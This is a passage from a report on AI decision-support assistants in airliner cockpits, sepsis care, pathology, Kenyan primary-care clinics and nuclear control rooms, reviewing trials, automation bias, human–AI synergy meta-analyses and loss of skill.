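Another approach is to give each task one holder at a time and always show the crew who that is. The assistant could display "radio: assistant" on the screen and ask the captain to acknowledge the change. If she doesn't answer, the log should record "no response" instead of "accepted". This would help investigators reconstruct what happened and let the first officer notice that nobody had confirmed the transfer.

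A clear record still won't make the arrangement fair if the captain had no realistic chance to catch the mistake. Pritchett's argument implies that designers should match responsibility with the means to exercise it, and that some responsibility for hidden or uncontrollable behaviour belongs to the people who built and approved the system. Accident investigators already look beyond the crew. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing had set off the chain of events. Such findings help prevent the next accident, but they don't settle legal liability, and they come too late to help a captain decide whether to let the assistant answer the radio.

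## Assistants in hospitals and industrial control rooms

The assistant on the Munich flight receives the fuel quantity, the route and the weather automatically. A doctor's AI assistant usually has only what someone has measured or written down. A control-room assistant has thousands of measurements but may have no record of what a worker in the plant is doing. These differences largely determine which parts of the cockpit design can be used in hospitals and control rooms.

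### How the working conditions differ

| | Time pressure | Data | Procedures | People | When an error shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner cockpit | Minutes in an emergency | Nearly complete for the aircraft, poor for the crew's plans | Checklists for most failures | Two pilots, plus controllers and the airline | Often within minutes |
| Emergency room, suspected sepsis | Hours, with constant interruptions | Many results missing on arrival | Guidelines, but ambiguous symptoms | Doctors, nurses and laboratory staff, across shifts | Within hours |
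| Pathology | Usually no immediate deadline | The whole tissue section is in the image | Set criteria, but personal ways of searching | Mostly one pathologist at a time | Months later, or never |
| Primary care clinic | About 11 to 16 minutes per visit | Only what the clinician measures or types | Guidelines for common conditions | One clinician, plus laboratory and pharmacy | Days later, or never |
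| Nuclear control room | Seconds to hours; automatic systems handle the fastest events | Thousands of plant measurements, little about people | Written steps for most operations | A crew, plus staff out in the plant | Soon, if an instrument shows it |

Checking is more valuable when feedback is slow. A crew that selects the wrong altitude can see the aircraft level off at the wrong height, but a clinician who sends a sick child home may never learn what happened. Njeri, who works in a Kenyan clinic, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent home a child with a suspected heart defect if an AI tool had not double-checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

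Control rooms resemble cockpits more closely than hospitals do. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) lists late diagnosis, choosing the wrong procedure and poor team coordination as common signs that operators have lost situation awareness. An airline instructor would recognize all three. Control rooms also have written procedures, which give the software the task model it needs to infer what the operator intends. A doctor's work rarely provides such a model.

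### Sepsis: suggesting the missing test

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours. Many US hospitals have software from the records company Epic that calculates a sepsis risk score from the patient's electronic record and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

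Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the sepsis score. (Shao Zhang's team is not the one that ran the diversion experiment.) All six ignored the score. An emergency doctor said that relying on the alerts would put her department three to four hours behind. Doctors often suspect sepsis when they first examine a patient, before the record contains much data, and order tests and antibiotics before the alert arrives. "I already know that, and I've already been treating them," the emergency doctor said. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to the alerts.

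Alerting a doctor to a problem she has already acted on is like warning a captain about storms she has already noticed. The software could in principle have checked whether the doctor had acted, because her orders were in the same record it used for its score.

The team's redesign, SepsisLab, supports the earlier step of gathering data. It plots the patient's past risk and a forecast for the next four hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. Beside the plot, it lists up to five missing laboratory tests, ranked by how much each would narrow the band. A doctor can click on a test to preview its effect before ordering it.

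The software decides whether to request more data from the predicted probability of sepsis, p. It calculates the entropy

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and suggests tests if e exceeds a threshold. With logarithms to base 2, e is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 when p is 0.9. To rank the tests, the software fills in all the missing results with plausible random values many times and measures how widely the predictions spread (U). For each missing test i, it then tries 500 possible results, measures the remaining spread with each one and takes the average (Uᵢ). The best test is the one with the largest reduction, U − Uᵢ. If the spread is 0.20 and would fall to 0.12 with a lactate result but only to 0.17 with a white cell count, lactate goes to the top of the list.

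Zhang and colleagues tried this on a database of past hospital patients. They hid all the laboratory results, as if each patient had just arrived, and let the algorithm reveal the ones it rated most useful. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

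That is a good result for a few tests, but the database contains only results that doctors had chosen to order, so it can't show how well the suggestions would work for tests nobody had thought of. A narrower prediction may also make no difference to treatment. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 30%, the patient would get the same treatment even if a blood test narrowed the range from 60–90% to 70–80%.

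The six clinicians then each spent about half an hour with a prototype loaded with ten patients' records. All of them liked the test suggestions, and some said the software now felt less like a competitor. One warned against showing too much at once. The clinicians' own complaints had shaped the design, so they were likely to approve of it. The study did not measure whether SepsisLab leads to earlier diagnoses or saves lives.

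SepsisLab is process-oriented support for a task where data are scarce, and the idea would suit a cockpit too. An assistant that can't narrow its fuel estimate could tell the pilot which wind report it needs. The missing data would be easier to get than in a hospital, because a pilot can request the report by radio, while a patient has to give blood and wait for the result.

### Pathology: where to look, without a verdict

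A pathologist examining a digital slide has all the image data from the start, but a few tumour cells may be hidden among hundreds of thousands of healthy ones. Martin Lindvall and colleagues designed a tool that takes the pathologist from one suspicious region to the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, who worked on flight diversions, the tool does not show whether the model classified a region as tumour or how confident it was. The pathologist therefore has to judge the tissue without seeing the model's conclusion.

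The designers set the detection threshold for sensitivity, so that the tool would miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms. This makes a negative result informative. Suppose one slide in five contains a tumour, and the tool leads the pathologist to it in 98% of those cases. If she correctly finds nothing in any suggested region, the chance that the slide still contains a tumour is

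(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8) ≈ 0.5%

With a tool that found only 80% of tumours, the figure would be nearly 5%.

In *Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021), six pathologists worked faster with a visual search tool while maintaining quality, and their trust in it grew as they used it. Lindvall told Linköping University that neglecting users' confidence could delay the introduction of such systems in healthcare. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023) describes another tool, which guides pathologists to regions at several magnifications. Pathologists using it had recall (the share of targets they found) and precision (the share of their findings that were right) about 20% better than the AI's alone.

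Showing a verdict can also work. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), eight pathologists read slides with and without an AI's probability score and heatmap, with at least four weeks between rounds. Across 3,824 readings, they were more accurate, more confident and faster with the AI. The tasks and readers differed from Lindvall's, so the results don't show whether hiding the verdict is better.

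False alarms from a highly sensitive assistant are also less disruptive in pathology than in a cockpit. A slide doesn't change, and the pathologist can check a false alarm with a glance at a moment of their choosing. In the cockpit, FOCUS put red boxes around instruments just after a lightning strike.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is the medical system closest to a shared-context assistant, and researchers have tested it on far more people than any cockpit prototype. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic medical record. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients.

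The first version, in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the history, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far and local guidelines to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

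Penda's designers had to learn when to interrupt clinicians. At first they ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians also lost time waiting for possible warnings until the designers added the green tick to show that none was coming.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda gave the second version to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the numbers of errors avoided per visit.

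| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

These results, from the main study period in March and April 2025, depended a lot on how the tool was rolled out. In the month before, clinicians had some initial training but little follow-up, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be chance. At first, both groups left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits. For the group without the tool, the software recorded warnings but did not show them. Staff who sat in with clinicians found that the tool often responded too slowly to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay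 to under three seconds. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach others, and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved red warnings and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

The error reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching. A clinician may take more care simply because she knows that managers count her red warnings. The share of the AI group's visits that triggered a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35% by the end, which suggests that clinicians had learned from the tool, though they may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings.

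Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. In both cases the software had generated red warnings. One patient's clinician was in the group that could not see the warnings. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen.

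Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. However, such reports cover only harm that somebody notices, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues looked directly for bad advice in 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda had the earlier version of the tool. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records, whereas Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none.

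### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, which ran from April to July 2025. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or a missed diagnosis. The researchers lost contact with only about 1% of the patients.

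Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect whether AI Consult halved the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

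Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes satisfactory in the AI group. They also rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of those warnings and partly followed 57%, and reviewers considered the clinicians' response justified in just 28% of cases. Because the trial added no incentives to use the tool, it is a fairer test of ordinary use than the 2025 study, but it does not show whether more coaching would have helped patients.

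The model cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills.

### Following a plant and a procedure together

*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an assistant for reactor operators that monitors their progress and assesses risk throughout a procedure. Its test used a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Operators shut the reactor down in stages. After the power fell automatically, they controlled the steam generator temperature by hand, checked the valves of the shutdown loop, and then engaged the shutdown condition.

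The valve check shows why software has to follow the plant and the procedure at the same time. The checklist shows each valve's expected state beside its actual state. If the next step is safe only when a certain valve is open, the software needs the valve's position as well as the operator's tick. The tick shows how far the operator has got in the procedure, but not whether the valve is open.

| Operator has ticked the step | Valve is open | Likely meaning | Useful response |
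| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The step is done | Show the next step |
| No | Yes | Somebody opened it without recording it, or it was already open | Ask for confirmation |
| Yes | No | A slip, a stuck valve or a faulty sensor | Warn before the next step |
| No | No | The operator hasn't reached this step | Stay quiet |

An assistant with only the plant data could not distinguish the last two rows. To make such comparisons, it also needs to know which control and which reading belong to each step. *AutoGraph* (2025) proposes storing these connections in a knowledge graph, much as AISA did for air traffic, so that software can carry out procedure steps as well as track them.

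The evidence is limited. Three graduate students in nuclear science, trained on the simulator, tested NuHF-Claw for 20 to 40 minutes each. Such a test can show that the software keeps up with a real procedure, but not that it prevents mistakes or that a licensed crew would want it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with four groups of 23 people. One group had AI decision support, but most of the participants were again students. Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments used licensed nuclear operators, but tested displays of conventional automation, not an AI assistant.

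*The OAPS solution* (2026) describes software that has the operator of a pressurised-water reactor enter her goal, so it doesn't have to guess. She enters the planned power changes, for example one after 20 minutes and another after 100, each at 1% of full power per minute. The software predicts the reactor's behaviour and recommends control inputs that keep power properly balanced between the top and bottom of the core. It limits its prompts to avoid overloading the operator. Its developers have validated the strategies on a simulator. Entering the goal suits work that people plan hours ahead, but it has the same weakness as the flight plan on the way to Munich. If the operator changes her plan without entering the change, the software will keep recommending inputs for the old one.

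### When the context is never recorded

In three of Penda's 12 safety reports, AI Consult could not have changed the outcome because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. Entering more detail would have fixed some of these cases, but a study in Nigeria suggests that this would not fully solve the problem.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Kano examine 660 patients, write a care plan for each, and revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient independently, and later compared both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

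The doctors who had met the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share for the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower. Three academic doctors rated the plans for 59 patients from the records alone. In their ratings, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points, while the treating doctors' ratings for the same patients showed no significant change. The Kenyan results may also overstate the benefit, because those reviewers also worked from records, and a tool that improves notes can make care look better than it was.

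Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with high blood pressure. The language model recommended more treatment, and the academic doctors gave it credit for this. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have better understood the long-term risk. Alternatively, the treating doctors may have judged from talking to the patient that the treatment wasn't a priority or wouldn't work. For example, the best plan changes if a patient says she can't afford daily tablets, even though her blood pressure reading is the same.

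To test whether missing information was the cause, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the doctor's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the doctor's plan, but it still made about 1.25 suggestions per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan further from the doctor's, down from 1.32. The doctor's notes may also have been incomplete, or the model may have weighed the same facts differently, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

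Writing something down doesn't guarantee that the software will use it either. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult still gave red warnings about injections after the notes said the patient was vomiting up all medication. If the patient agreed, recording the whole conversation could capture more, but not how ill the patient looked.

An assistant like this can share the record, the gaps in it and the reasons for its warnings. It can't share a bedside impression that nobody has put into words, so its advice should allow for one. For example, AI Consult could show the clinician a question about whether the patient can keep tablets down, instead of marking the injection as an error. It could then save the answer for the next clinician.

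## Over-reliance and loss of skill

People sometimes follow software when it is wrong, and they fail to notice what it has missed. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. On the Munich flight, the captain makes an error of commission if the assistant wrongly recommends Salzburg and she goes there without checking the storms. She makes an error of omission if the assistant gives no warning about fog at Vienna and she never looks at the forecast herself. But people don't obey every assistant. Clinicians in Kenya fully followed only a fifth of AI Consult's red warnings.

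Loss of skill is a separate problem. It appears when the assistant isn't working and a captain plans a diversion less well than she did before she started using the assistant. Researchers can provoke errors of commission and omission in an afternoon by making the software fail. To measure lost skill, they have to test people without the assistant after months or years of use and compare the results with how well those people performed before they had it.

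### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which was mostly about chemical plants and power stations, explained why automation might cause such problems. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

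Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine timing, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. If the process then oscillates, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction caused it. Knowledge that people rarely use is also harder to recall. An operator who has to take over suddenly also needs time to work out the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

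Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Better automation can make these problems worse. Suppose a pilot flies 500 flights a year. If she has to intervene on one flight in ten, she gets 50 chances a year to practise. If she has to intervene on one flight in 10,000, she gets one chance in 20 years. That failure is also likely to be unusual, because engineers will have dealt with the common ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the first generation of operators to monitor automated systems was relying on skills learned through manual work, which later generations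 would never acquire.

### Automation bias in simulators

In the 1990s, researchers began to measure how often people make errors by over-relying on automation. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. The researchers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of omission and commission.

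The best-known event was a false engine-fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to the false message. Part of this may be sensible caution, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring an engine fire can be fatal, but the pilots could have checked the other indicators.

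*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a more controlled experiment. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points along a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

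| | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The aid still improved their overall score, so it would have looked like a success in an evaluation that reported only that score.

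The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind trust in it doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, the pairs made about as many errors as those working alone. This is weaker evidence about airline crews, because crews train to check each other and the student "copilots" also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka adds that the bias persisted in a parallel NASA study of pilots in pairs, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

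More recent experiments show the same tendency with tools presented as AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Much as Bainbridge would have predicted, recruiters in a 2022 study who were given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those given an AI that the researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

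There is much less evidence about language models in a cockpit, little more than the case of the two pilots at Telluride who crashed after getting wrong advice about the flaps.

### How much the machine does

If the difficulty is in monitoring a machine and taking over from it, a machine that does more of the work should cause more trouble when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more within a stage or helps with later stages.

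Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
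| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

Tau shows how consistently a measure rose or fell, not by how much. The drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. There the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, though the second figure is uncertain because apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Still, the same distinction separates a co-pilot that highlights problems at Salzburg from one that recommends Vienna. Onnasch's team suggests that people who choose an action themselves stay aware enough to carry on when the automation fails.

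Critics have challenged the use of students as participants in most of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the idea with professional operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of software support, and the researchers found no trade-off.

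Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the support software kept working, and good software might well help operators deal with a stuck valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. Operators did rate themselves as further out of the loop as automation increased. The point about the valve seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues themselves describe the evidence from complex simulations as ambiguous.

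### Beating the human, or beating both

A pilot with an assistant may do better than a pilot alone and still do worse than the assistant alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the human alone and "human–AI synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, people did several tasks with similar help from an AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People did better with the AI's help, but the AI was more accurate on its own. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

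Simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person makes the final choice between two answers. She corrects a share c of its wrong answers and overturns a share d of its right ones. The accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if

c / d > a / (1 − a)

To avoid lowering accuracy when she overrules an AI that is right 73% of the time, an operator has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to be 19 times as likely. Suppose she catches half of the 95% system's errors and wrongly overrules only 3% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, she fixes 25 answers and spoils about 28, so the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone. The pair still does far better than she would alone if her own accuracy is 80%.

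The 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Both analyses report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in pooled standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

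| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect sizes | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

The ranges are 95% intervals. They overlap, so the figures don't show that synergy has got worse with newer models, but they give no sign that it has improved. Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes in the 2026 analysis come with a score for the AI alone. Without that score, researchers can report that their assistant helps people, but they can't tell whether a person working with the assistant does better than the assistant alone.

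In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, results depended most on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. The combination outperformed both when the human was better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Combinations showed losses on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain on creative tasks such as writing (+0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the human and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies, but it is consistent with the case for dividing the work by what each does well.

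A forecasting study gives a further hint of what happens as models improve. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models predicted how new ventures would fare. Averaging the best person's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than using the model's forecasts alone. However, the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so people could not discuss them with the model.

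Most of these experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included feedback on results. When the AI explained its answers, synergy was +0.30 with feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this gap.

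Results from volunteers judging 30 hotel reviews may not apply to airline pilots. And as long as the law requires a pilot, it is worthwhile to aim for a pilot and AI that together perform better than the pilot alone. But these results undermine the common argument that a human and a machine together must be safer than either alone because each can catch the other's mistakes.

### Working without it

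Evidence on lost skill is scarcer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance, which can't reveal a slow decline in skill.

In the study that has drawn the most attention, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor used the AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

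Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Lost skill is one explanation. Perhaps the doctors had become used to a box appearing around each polyp and searched less carefully without it. But this was an observational study, with no centres that went without AI for comparison. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If the AI was helping, something else may have lowered detection in both groups, although less careful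 searching by the doctors could have done that as well. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability, and it might be easier to reverse.

Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues graded 16 airline pilots on routine and non-routine flights in a 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the level of automation and made systems fail. The pilots' hand-eye skills, which Casner compared to tying shoes or riding a bike, held up fairly well. Their weaknesses were in thinking about the flight, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was.

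This finding partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine manual control to fade, but supports her worry about knowledge that people don't use. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same 16 pilots, so they could not observe a decline directly. The result is still a concern for designers of AI co-pilots. An autopilot mostly replaces skills that seem to last, whereas a diversion assistant collects the weather, works out the fuel and compares the airports, which is the kind of work that seems to need practice.

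### A shared picture or a shared mistake

Shared context ought to help with some of this. If the captain has followed the plan for Vienna with the assistant since the Balkans, she already has the picture of the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build. If the assistant fails, she takes over already knowing the fuel and the weather. An assistant that alerts her only in an emergency would not prepare her in this way.

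The direct evidence for this is weak. In the Hanover scenario, pilots who got continuous hints did better than those who got only recommendations, though that difference may be due to chance. They did worse than pilots who had no AI evaluation. This result gives no reason to think that an engaged pilot with an assistant is as alert as one without an assistant.

Sharing context also removes a check. Suppose the first officer enters a required fuel reserve for Vienna that is 400 kilograms too low. The assistant uses that entry and displays a comfortable margin, which the captain reads back. The readback confirms that all three are using the same number, but nobody has checked whether it is right. If the assistant had calculated the reserve separately, the two figures would have differed and somebody would have asked why.

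When Skitka's pairs of students watched the same screen with the same aid, the second person made no detectable difference. Agreement is most informative when the parties reached it from different information. An assistant's agreement with the crew therefore adds little if it takes its goal from the crew, its weather data from the crew's source and its fuel reserve from the crew's entry.

Tracking the pilot's attention could backfire in a similar way. A pilot who has flown for a year with FOCUS drawing boxes around neglected instruments may start to wait for the boxes, and then she will miss whatever the eye tracker misses. The FOCUS trial was too short to show whether that would happen.

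Shared context does not give operators practice either. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. This applies to a captain who watches the assistant prepare Vienna, however well she understands what it is doing. As the assistant gathers and compares more of the information during quiet flight, she does less of that work herself.

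### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Less over-reliance in experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, mostly with lay people on simple tasks | Users like the system less and have no help while they form a view |
| Show how sure the AI is | Mixed; depends on whether the AI is less sure when it is wrong | A model can be wrong with high confidence |
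| Explain, and give feedback on results | Synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, across different studies | Needs many cases with a known right answer |
| Teach people about automation bias | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 in Skitka's second experiment | Training time; no effect on missed events |
| Tell people to verify, or print "Verify" beside each instruction | No significant effect in the same experiment | More to read |
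| Practise without the assistant | No figure; Bainbridge argues for it from the way skills fade | Simulator time, or slower work |

A plausible explanation for the mixed results on uncertainty is that AIs differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in this separation. The better the separation, the more often person and AI together outperformed either alone. In the earlier formula, a useful confidence figure raises c without raising d, which a system that reports 90% for nearly every answer can't do. Before manufacturers put a percentage on the display, they should therefore have to show that it is lower when the answer is wrong.

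Some pilots in the diversion experiment proposed forming their own judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion. This protects against accepting a wrong suggestion, but it can't help a crew that doesn't realize it has a decision to make.

The table lists little that helps with errors of omission. Warning students about these errors didn't reduce them, and neither did adding a second person or a prompt. Bainbridge instead wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, with alarms on the alarms if necessary, because people can't be relied on to notice a rare event unaided. For the assistant on the Munich flight, showing "radio not monitored" on the display would probably help more than warning the crew to stay vigilant.

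Practice is the only remedy in the table aimed at lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions if that was impossible. She advised teaching general strategies because operators cannot rehearse responses to unforeseen faults. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

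If Casner's results hold, airlines should spend part of that time on planning as well as on hand flying. On a quiet flight, a crew could hide the assistant's table, choose a diversion airport themselves and then compare their choice with the table. This would take a few minutes and give the pilots practice and some of the feedback that most of the experiments lacked. It would also show them where the assistant's answer differs from theirs at a time when they don't need to divert.

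## Testing and certifying a shared-context assistant
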